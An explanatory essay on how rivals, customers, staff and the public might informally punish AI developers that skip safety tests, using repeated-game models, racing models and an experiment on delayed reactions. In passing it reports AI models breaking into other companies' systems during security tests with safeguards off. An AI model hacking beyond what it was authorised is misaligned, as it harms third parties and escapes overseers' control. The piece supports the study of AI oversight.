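# Enforcing safety testing by AI developers through peer and reputational sanctions

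## Why skipping a safety test pays, and who can punish it

Companies that build advanced AI models usually test them before release. A safety test evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before anyone uses the model or the developer releases it. Testers might check whether the model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, or whether it breaks into computers it wasn't asked to access. Much of this testing is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that there is little evidence yet on how well these work in the long run. A developer that skips a test may therefore break only its own promise. The question is whether its rivals, customers, investors, staff and the public can make skipping tests unprofitable without a fine or a lawsuit.

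Suppose a developer, Firm A, has a model that is ready except for one safety test, which takes three months. Skipping the test would let A start selling the model in January instead of April, and on launch day nobody outside the firm could tell whether A had run it. The test would have revealed a weakness that someone may exploit three years later, mostly hurting people who aren't A's customers. A's rival, Firm B, has a similar model and the same choice.

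### What a test costs, and who gets the benefit

Testing could plausibly delay a release by a quarter. GPT-4 went through six months of testing and OpenAI's later o3 model only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of a Financial Times report of April 2025. People involved said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. In August 2026, however, OpenAI expanded testing of its coming Astra model and slowed the release because it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. More than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded from further evaluations that the model did reach that level.

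Safety work takes money and staff as well as time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stricter security, and estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Both statements concern safeguards in general, so they give only a rough idea of what a single test takes. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. By skipping a test, a firm also avoids the risk that its model will fail. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and its head of safety systems told the Associated Press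 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

The biggest loss from testing is probably the developer's lead. Mathur reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Amodei has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, but if he is roughly right about the gap, a three-month delay could use up most of a leader's lead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says a lead can bring customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. It also says there may be no first-mover advantage, because a latecomer can learn from the pioneer's research and see the market more clearly. *AI Safety and Competition*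 (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds both effects in its model. First-mover advantages lead to premature release, but firms may also hold back so that a rival does the experimenting for them. Firm A therefore gains from skipping the test only if releasing early is worth something to it.

Most of the test's benefit goes to other people. Askell and colleagues point out that an AI failure can hurt people who never bought the product, and that future generations cannot penalise anyone for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from Firm A's weakness fits all three descriptions.

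This makes testing partly a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. Outsiders are safer because A tested, and they pay A nothing. B gains as well, because an accident at one developer can turn customers and politicians against all of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one case of this, in which a company supplies a language model to competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it captures only part of the value that safety has for those firms.

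The word "partly" is there because A also benefits from testing. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for making models behave as intended. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a compatible but more pessimistic point, that competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident while neglecting research on rare catastrophes. The example is about a test for something that might happen in three years because customers don't notice when such a test is missing, though they do notice a model that deletes their files.

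### The choice as a table

Suppose firms A and B each earn 10 when both test. Skipping the test alone lets a firm release a quarter before its rival and take customers worth 3 from it. Each skipped test also costs both firms 1, the present value of the damage that a possible later accident would do to the industry's reputation. If A skips alone, it earns 10 + 3 − 1 = 12, and B earns 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. If both skip, neither gets a lead and each earns 10 − 2 = 8. Each cell lists A's profit first.

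| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A skips** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Each firm earns 2 more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. So both skip and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include the harm to outsiders, since neither firm pays for it.

The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order is open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the race between two AI powers in a matrix of this form, but argues that racing serves neither side's interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, lets readers put their own estimates of catastrophe into the game. In the game here, if the shared cost of a skipped test rises from 1 to 4, the dilemma disappears,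 because a firm that skips alone earns 9, less than the 10 it gets by testing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading model outruns safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If firms respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. Informal punishment is therefore most needed where skipping a test poses little risk to the firms themselves, however large the risk to others.

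### When developers can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, start from the same dilemma and ask what would get a firm out of it. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B testing. A should test if

*p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 6 > *p* × 12 + (1 − *p*) × 8.

With these numbers A should never test, because the right side is larger by 2 for every *p*. Their five factors are the five ways to change the inequality. A can become more confident that B will test (high trust). The 10 can rise (shared upside), and so can the 6, which means a firm loses less when it tests and its rival does not (low exposure). The 12 can fall (low advantage), and so can the 8 (shared downside).

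A sanction mainly reduces the 12 that a firm gets by skipping the test alone. Suppose that any firm that skips loses 3 in cancelled orders and departing staff. If its rival tests, skipping now brings 9, compared with 10 for testing. If its rival skips, skipping brings 5, compared with 6 for testing, so testing is better either way. Now suppose, perhaps more realistically, that a firm loses the 3 only if it skips while its rival tests, because nobody singles out a firm for doing what everyone does. Skipping alone still brings 9, but skipping together brings 8 again. A should then test only if *p*, the probability that its rival tests, is above two-thirds, so a sanction of the same size deters only a firm that is already fairly confident that its rival will test.

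Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. Only self-regulation and market forces could work without the state, so the comparison offers limited support for relying on those two alone. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that they simplify, since real firms invest in safety by degrees, may neglect it unintentionally, and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept its word.

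*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

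The model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. The commitment isn't credible if the firm can skip a test in secret.

This is theory, and the effect of adding competitors depends on the model's assumptions. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, the danger begins with the second competitor, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The problem shown in the table can arise with only two firms.

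### What changes when the firms meet again

As Fudenberg and Koh note, the firms in the Chicago model decide only once, so nobody can respond to a skipped test. Real developers release one AI model after another, which can be modeled as a repeated game, where the same parties meet again and can base later choices on earlier ones. Suppose A and B play the game in the table every quarter, each time with a new AI model and a new test to run or skip.

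B can now follow a trigger strategy, in which it tests until it learns that A has skipped a test, and skips its own tests from then on. A gains 2 in the quarter when it skips alone, but afterwards both firms earn 8 a quarter instead of 10. Because B punishes A by skipping tests, the punishment also harms outsiders, which is one reason to look for other sanctions.

A weighs later losses by its discount factor, which is the present value of one unit of profit that arrives one period later. If the factor is 0.95 per quarter, a loss of 1 counts as 0.81 if it comes in a year and 0.54 if it comes in three years. A firm that fears running out of money, or expects the race to be over soon, has a lower factor. Askell and colleagues think repetition generally makes cooperation easier, but warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that firms play only once. The full calculation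 is in the next section.

The observation lag is the time from the skipped test until others can learn of it. The harm lag is the time from the skipped test until any harm appears, which is three years in the example. If an employee tells a journalist after six months, the observation lag is two quarters, and punishment can begin long before anyone gets hurt. If nobody talks, others may learn of the omission only when the harm arrives, or never, if no one traces the harm to the missing test. Until B finds out, A can skip the test again every quarter and gain another 2 each time.

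Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes restraint harder to sustain. Such lags do occur. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026, but Google did not disclose it until 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A skipped safety test leaves less evidence than that accident, which had victims who might have noticed it.

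### Who can punish

An informal sanction is a loss that others impose on a firm without a court, a regulator or a legal penalty. A peer sanction comes from rival developers or their staff, through public criticism, exclusion or a refusal to share. A reputational sanction is the loss of business, capital, staff or goodwill because others now think worse of the firm. Fines, by contrast, need a rule and an authority to enforce it. Damages normally need a victim and a cause that a court can trace, so they have to wait out the harm lag, while informal sanctions can start as soon as someone knows about the skipped test. Askell and colleagues also note that a firm may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost more than it could ever pay.

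| Possible punisher | What it can withhold | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Joint research, shared information, public support | Can judge a published test report; sees little of A's internal work |
| Customers | Orders, renewals, a higher price for a safer product | What A publishes, and failures they run into themselves |
| Investors | Capital, or a high share price | A's accounts and what managers tell them; seldom whether a given test took place |
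| Staff | Their work, and their silence | Often that the test did not take place, at once |
| Press and public | Goodwill and political tolerance | Leaks, victims' reports, answers to journalists' questions |

The people who know that a developer has skipped a safety test are mostly not the ones who can punish it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that staff find out first, but one engineer's resignation does A little harm. Customers could do more harm by taking their business elsewhere, but Askell and colleagues expect most of them to have very limited information about how safe a system is. Customers could learn more by waiting for failures to show up, but only after those failures had done harm.

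It is unclear whether investors encourage or discourage safety delays. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced its delay, eleven days after they began trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This suggests that a delay for safety need not frighten shareholders, but it is weak evidence for anything more. WPXI's article gives no reason for the rise, and one day's trading in a newly listed company could reflect many things.

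Someone must also be willing to take a loss to punish a developer. A customer who drops A's model for a worse one bears that loss alone, while everyone benefits from the deterrence, so each potential punisher has a reason to leave the job to others (second-order free riding).

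## Working out whether a late sanction still deters

Suppose some of Firm A's customers, staff or rivals are willing to punish it for skipping a test. A may still skip the test if the punishment comes late enough. How late depends on whether A skips one test or keeps skipping tests until someone notices, so the two cases need separate calculations, both of which use invented numbers.

### One skipped test

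Let *G* be A's gain from skipping a single test, and *S* the loss it would suffer if the sanction came at once. Others discover the omission with probability *p*, and they do so *L* quarters after it happened. A cares less about later losses, so each quarter of waiting multiplies the sanction by A's discount factor, δ. People may also punish an old offence less severely than a fresh one. This is sanction decay, and it multiplies the sanction each quarter by φ, the share of its force that survives. The threat deters A if

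*p* × *S* × (δφ)ᴸ ≥ *G*.

If *G* = 4, *S* = 40, *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.95 and φ = 0.85, A's expected loss from an immediate sanction is 20, five times its gain from skipping the test. Each quarter of delay reduces the expected loss to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, of its previous value. After about 7.5 quarters it drops below 4, and A does better by skipping the test. Without decay (φ = 1), the sanction would still deter A if it were delayed by up to about 31 quarters.

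| Quarters until discovery | Expected loss with decay | Expected loss without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 10.8 |

A gains 4 by skipping the test. If an employee would talk to a journalist after six months, A expects to lose 13, which is more than it gains. If nobody would learn of the omission until the harm appeared three years later, A expects to lose only 1.5, so it skips the test.

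Doubling *S* extends the deadline by only 3.2 quarters, and so does making discovery certain, because either change doubles a deterrent that shrinks by a fifth every quarter. To deter A over a lag of three years, *S* would have to be about 104 instead of 40. The sanction may jump that much once harm occurs, since people will probably be angrier about a skipped test that has hurt someone than about one that has hurt nobody. But A can't lose more than it is worth, and if it has run out of money by then, it loses nothing further.

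### Why a sanction might fade

With these numbers, a sanction that arrives three years late still deters only if φ is at least 0.92, meaning that the sanction loses no more than 8% of its force each quarter. There are several reasons to think it loses more, though the evidence for them is thin.

A late sanction can be weaker because attention fades. A journalist who would report a skipped test in the week of the launch may not bother once the model is two generations old. The managers who decided to skip the test may also have left, and their successors can say that the firm now does things differently. Staff who would have resigned at the time have less reason to resign over a former boss's decision.

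Blame also gets harder to assign, at least when people wait for the harm before they punish. Over three years A will have updated the model, customers will have built their own software around it, and other developers will have released models with similar weaknesses. It may be impossible to tell whether the missing test would have prevented the accident. But a leaked email with the words "we skipped the test" is as clear after three years as after three weeks.

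Finally, A may become indispensable. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around A's model can't easily cancel the contract, even if its managers are angry. Askell and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that a lead can bring customers who find it hard to switch. If they are right, the head start A gained by skipping the test also protects it from later punishment.

However, growth could also make a later sanction larger. A start-up with few customers has little business to lose today but may have a great deal in three years, so its φ could be above 1. The value of 0.85 is therefore a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

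### Skipping until someone notices

A firm that gets away with skipping one test will probably skip the next. Suppose now that A gains *G* in every quarter until others find out, *L* quarters after it began. From then on it loses *S* in every quarter, compared with what it would have earned by testing all along. In today's terms, its gains add up to

*G* × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δᴸ⁻¹) = *G* × (1 − δᴸ) / (1 − δ),

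and its losses add up to *S* × δᴸ / (1 − δ). The losses are at least as large as the gains if

δᴸ ≥ *G* / (*G* + *S*).

In the game from the previous section, A gains 2 a quarter while it is the only one skipping tests. Once B responds with its trigger strategy, A earns 8 a quarter instead of 10, so it loses 2. The right-hand side is therefore 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat deters A if B finds out within 13.5 quarters, or just over three years.

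The limit shrinks quickly as a firm becomes less patient. A firm with *G* = 4, *S* = 6 and δ = 0.9 has a limit of only 8.7 quarters, even though its punishment is larger relative to its gain than in the first example. Suppose also that in each quarter there is a 10% chance that the firm goes out of business or the race ends. The punishment may then never come, so the firm's effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the limit falls to about 4.3 quarters.

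Decay works differently here than after a single skipped test, because A is still skipping tests when others catch it, so its latest offence is always fresh. But the punishers may tire later. If A goes back to testing and its quarterly loss then shrinks by 15% a quarter, the limit falls from 8.7 quarters to 4.7, even with no risk that the firm exits.

### When the punishment is a race

B's trigger strategy punishes A by making the whole industry more dangerous, and the two conditions don't account for that danger. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes it in a model. Firms in that model don't decide separately whether to test, so it applies to skipped tests only to the extent that skipping them lets capabilities get ahead of safety.

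Each firm picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between these. A firm with capability *a* whose rival has capability *b* earns profit at a rate of exp(α*a* − β*b*), with α larger than β. Its own progress therefore raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both firms raises both profits. While the leading model is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the hazard is the probability of this per unit of time. If both firms advance as fast as safety research (pacing), there is no risk.

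Suppose first that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, and that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values it at least as highly as an endless race between equals. They sustain it with a trigger strategy, in which both firms race forever if either one stops pacing.

The threat is credible because racing is by then in each firm's own interest. With α = 2, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.75, a firm whose rival is racing lowers the logarithm of its profit by 2 if it gives up one unit of capability. Giving up that unit also lowers its accumulated exposure to disaster, which counts on the same scale, but by at most 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The loss is larger than the benefit, so the firm prefers to race.

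Suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, until deployment. A firm that breaks the agreement then has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time its rival notices. The rival then races too, but the lead never closes because both firms are moving at full speed. The cheating firm keeps part of its gain permanently, whereas in the simpler calculation above the gain stopped on discovery.

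The effect of the lag depends on the hazard. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag. When it is at least (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because fear of the disaster is enough without a punishment. Between those values, they can sustain pacing only up to a critical lag, *L\**, at which a firm is indifferent between pacing and secretly racing.

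With a constant hazard *h* the critical lag is easy to calculate. Let α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, and let firms discount the future at a rate of 3 per unit of time. Pacing forever is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit. Secretly racing is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + *h*) − exp(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + *h*) − 1/(2 + *h*)].

If *h* is 0.75, racing is worth 0.364 when the rival reacts at once and 0.444 when it never reacts. Pacing is worth 0.4, and *B*(*L*) reaches that value at a lag of about 0.27.

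The table applies the same formula to three hazards, and its results do not appear in the paper. A unit of time has no fixed length in the model, so the last two columns assume a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, for which one unit is about 28 quarters.

| Hazard per unit of time | Critical lag in units of time | Risk of disaster per quarter | Critical lag in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
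| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.6% | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 3.1% | 17.3 |

The tolerable lag rises from under eight months to over four years as the quarterly risk goes from 2.1% to 3.1%. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster to within one percentage point, so developers can't use the model to work out how quickly they must catch their rivals. The model is still a reason to want much shorter lags than the simple conditions suggest. It also confirms that patience raises the critical lag, which at a hazard of 0.75 goes from 0.27 to 0.63 when the discount rate is 1.5 instead of 3.

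The punishment in this model also hurts people who had no part in the agreement, because with a constant hazard, a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster. Cancelled orders or departing staff would punish A without pushing B to race, and might also reduce A's lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag instead, for instance with an embedded evaluator who can see a developer's unreleased models.

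### When nobody wants to go first

The analysis so far assumes that the firms start out cooperating. If they are already racing, one of them has to slow down first, and a lag delays its reward for doing so. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

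In this model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops permanently. When one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster, because its rival is pushing the technology further. Once the rival finds out, it stops too if the technology is already dangerous enough.

If news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) in which both firms race until disaster strikes. Other equilibria, in which both stop, can still exist. In one numerical example, racing forever is worth about 1.18 per unit of current profit, while stopping together is worth 10. The endless race is an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, even though disaster strikes, on average, one unit into a race. The delay must be this long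 because stopping together is worth so much more that a firm gains by stopping first even if there is only a slim chance that its rival will follow in time.

Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if news travels fast enough. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so both go somewhat past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. This overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay, so it shrinks as news travels faster.

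Faster news can also keep firms racing. Suppose each firm fears that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever it sees. If the firms agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less it loses by waiting. In the example, if each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, an agreement to stop on the same day can't be sustained once the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 units of time. Stopping first and trusting a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. At delays between these two values, every equilibrium is an endless race.

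Something similar could happen if developers agreed to start running a new test in January. Each might run it if reporting were slow, but wait to see whether the others had if reporting were somewhat faster. The danger is probably smaller for tests than in the model, because a firm that tests first and finds itself alone can stop testing the next quarter. The example also works only if firms are nearly certain their rival is reckless.

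### When a long lag matters less

Firms that are patient enough can cooperate despite any fixed lag. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove this by dividing one repeated game into several. If news of a skipped test arrives at most three quarters late, A and B can treat their relationship as four separate games, one for each quarter of the year. What B does each January then depends only on what A did in earlier Januaries, which B has always heard about by then.

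Each of the four games has no lag, but a year passes between moves, so the discount factor per move falls from 0.95 to 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. In general, a lag of at most *K* periods turns a discount factor of δ into δᴷ⁺¹. The game from the previous section needs a factor of at least 0.5 when punishment comes in the next quarter, so with the lag it needs δᴷ⁺¹ ≥ 0.5. This is the same as the condition for repeated skipping, with *L* = *K* + 1.

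For any lag, then, a sanction can deter a firm that is patient enough. A firm with *G* = 4 and *S* = 6 that expects discovery after 12 quarters needs a discount factor of about 0.93 per quarter to be deterred. Many established companies may be that patient. But a firm with a 10% chance of disappearing each quarter has an effective factor of at most 0.9, however patient its owners are, so the theorem may offer little reassurance about AI developers. Fudenberg and colleagues also allow for news that takes arbitrarily long or never comes, under stricter assumptions about what the players see or can tell each other. However, they require the chance that news never comes to be small, and for a skipped safety test it could easily be large.

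A lag can even help when the evidence is ambiguous. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) models a firm that sells to one customer after another. Customers can see whether the firm's products turn out well but not how careful the firm is, and careful firms sometimes make bad products. To keep the firm careful, customers must stop buying after some bad results, so they occasionally punish a firm that did nothing wrong.

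Suppose a firm earns a profit of 1 per period if it is careful and an extra 0.5 if it is careless. Its products turn out badly 10% of the time if it is careful and 30% of the time if it isn't. If everyone sees the results at once, a careful firm can earn at most 0.75 on average, because mistaken punishments take away the rest. If the firm is very patient, it can earn about 0.88 when the results always come out one period late, and about 0.94 when the lag is three periods.

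The lag helps because one threat can cover several periods. The customers wait for a run of results and punish only if all of them are bad, and fear of that punishment keeps the firm careful in each of those periods. If results were immediate, the customers would have to threaten the firm separately each period. Obara and Bhaskar trace the idea to Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, who showed in 1991 that players can do better when several periods' signals come out together.

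An unpredictable lag is worse than a predictable one of the same average length. If results are equally likely to come out at once or two periods late, the firm in the example can earn only about 0.86. The 2019 draft still lacks proofs of this general result and of the upper limit on what the firm can earn, so both need some caution.

This argument applies to accidents better than to skipped tests. Someone with the right documents can check whether A ran a test. Outsiders who can't see those documents may try to infer carelessness from A's accidents, but careful developers have accidents too, so outsiders would do better to judge several together than to boycott A after the first. They would have to remember the early accidents, and A would have to care about a later punishment, so sanction decay and impatience would both reduce the benefit of waiting.

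### What happens when people react slowly

The theory assumes that firms calculate. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paid students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to play prisoner's dilemmas, to test how real people respond to a lag. The computer paired the students anonymously and gave each a new partner after 60 seconds.

In one version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked and saw their partner's switches immediately. In a second, the 60 seconds consisted of eight turns, and players learned what their partner had done only at the end of each turn. A third had just one turn. Two cooperating players each earned points at a rate of 10, and a player who cooperated while the other defected earned nothing. The other two payoffs varied. The table shows how much of the time the median pair spent cooperating, once players had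 gained some experience.

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff when both defect | Immediate reactions | Eight turns | One turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

When players could react at once, they typically matched a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting gained almost nothing. Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. If someone defected earlier, the pair usually returned to cooperation soon afterwards.

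With eight turns, cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs. The median pair never cooperated when mutual defection paid almost as well as mutual cooperation. The payoffs in the game between A and B make cooperation relatively easy. On the experiment's scale, skipping alone would pay 15 and skipping together would pay 5, which is close to the first row.

In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of turns from two to 60, using the payoffs in the second row. Cooperation never got going with two or four turns. As the turns became shorter it rose almost in a straight line, and with 60 turns it came close to the level for immediate reactions. This matched a formula that they had derived from the theory, in which the share of time spent cooperating is

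1 − √2 × *x* × τ / (10 − *y*).

Here *x* is the payoff for defecting alone, *y* is the payoff when both defect, and τ is the lag as a share of the game. For A and B, with *x* = 15 and *y* = 5, predicted cooperation disappears once the lag reaches about 24% of the time they expect to compete. That is 28 months if they expect to compete for ten years, but less than nine months if they expect to compete for three.

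Those months are not a forecast. The students played for small sums, knew when each game would end, and were certain to learn what their partner had done. They could punish a partner only by defecting themselves. The experiment is good evidence that slow reactions undermine cooperation even when discovery is certain. But its longest lag was one minute, so it can't show whether customers or employees would still punish a firm years later.

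The expected length of the relationship probably matters outside this design too. Friedman and Oprea cite experiments by Dal Bó in which partners had no fixed end date but were told the chance that each round would be their last. Cooperation depended strongly on that chance. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 10% risk each quarter that the firm exits or the race ends halved the longest lag at which a sanction still deters.

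## Making a skipped test visible before the harm

Firm A's customers, staff and rivals may be able to punish it within weeks if they act when they learn that it skipped a test. If they wait until the untested model hurts someone, the harm lag delays the punishment. That lag is three years in the example and is often longer than the critical lag, beyond which a threat stops deterring.

Waiting for harm also leaves most offenders unpunished, because most skipped tests will probably never lead to an accident. Suppose one in twenty does, and people then trace the accident to the missing test. With the discount factor and decay used earlier, the sanction would have to be about 1,040 to outweigh A's gain of 4. If others had an even chance of learning about the omission after one quarter, a sanction of 10 would be enough.

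Punishing the omission has disadvantages too. An omission that has hurt nobody will probably cause less anger, so people may be unwilling to impose even the smaller sanction. They may also punish A for skipping a test that would have found nothing. And unlike the victim of an accident, they need to know what A was supposed to do, which means having read A's safety framework (its published policy on which tests it runs and what it does when a risk threshold is reached).

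### What outsiders need to know

To establish that a developer skipped a test, someone has to know which tests it promised, whether it ran them, which version of the model it tested, what the results were, and which decision the tests came before. The developer can mislead people about any of these. For instance, a promise to run only "appropriate evaluations" is so vague that the developer can hardly break it.

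The version tested matters because a test on an early model may miss what the released one can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grew out of a team that examined GPT-4 before its 2023 release. According to an account of that work, which METR later quoted in a note on its auditing role, reliably judging the launch model's dangerous capabilities would require experiments on the final version.

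Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so release isn't the only decision that matters. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before public deployment is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Chan inferred that the evaluations published before a release may not represent the conditions in which the developer has used the model.

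A developer can also report a result accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public learned of the difference because METR had read both versions.

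A developer could settle most of these points in advance by publishing a dated list of tests, each with the model version, the test conditions and the decision that has to wait for the result. Anyone could then see on launch day which tests had no result. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial before it starts. The list wouldn't show whether the results were true, so someone would still have to check them.

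### Comparing the channels

Outsiders can learn about a skipped test in at least seven ways. The entries in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how quickly or reliably each way works.

| Channel | When it could reveal a skipped test | Main cost | How a firm could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Never by itself; it records the promise | Low | Vague wording, or a change shortly before launch |
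| System card | Launch day | Staff time at the developer | Leaving a test out, or describing it loosely |
| Scorecard | At the next edition, often months later | A small research team | Writing documents to satisfy the criteria |
| Outside evaluation | Shortly before or after launch | Skilled testers and access to the model | Supplying an early version, or allowing too little time |
| Embedded evaluator | Within days, including for internal models | Skilled staff, and a risk of leaks | Restricting access, or redacting the findings |
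| Whistleblower | Within days | Falls mostly on one employee | Telling few people, or threatening those who talk |
| Incident report | After something has gone wrong | An investigation | Reporting late, or describing the cause narrowly |

The easiest place to start is probably the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, so some of this disclosure is no longer voluntary. But the developer writes the card, so if a test is missing, the developer may have skipped it or may have run it and withheld the result.

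Whistleblowers can resolve that ambiguity fastest because they know what happened inside the firm. At about the time OpenAI released o3, people told the Financial Times that the company had shortened the model's testing. Such leaks deter developers partly because a developer can't assume they will stay rare, but outsiders can't rely on them happening. An employee may also know about one missing test without knowing that another team ran an equivalent one.

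Outside evaluators can test some models without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, three of which had no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen that anyone can download. Such evaluations can show that a released model is dangerous, but not whether the developer knew, and they come too late to stop a release that nobody can undo.

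Most incident reports come after harm, but an incident can also expose a weakness before it leads to a more serious incident. OpenAI disclosed that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This disclosure gave outsiders a reason to ask about the conditions of its other tests.

### What scorecards can catch

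Scorecards save customers and journalists from reading every framework and system card themselves. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers on evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight developers and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The indicators include governance and research as well as testing, so a firm could skip a test and still raise its grade by doing better in other areas.

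*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, checks whether companies disclose each of 100 items about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from newly added items and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score illustrates the limits of this method, because a company can disclose a great deal about a model that nobody considers especially dangerous.

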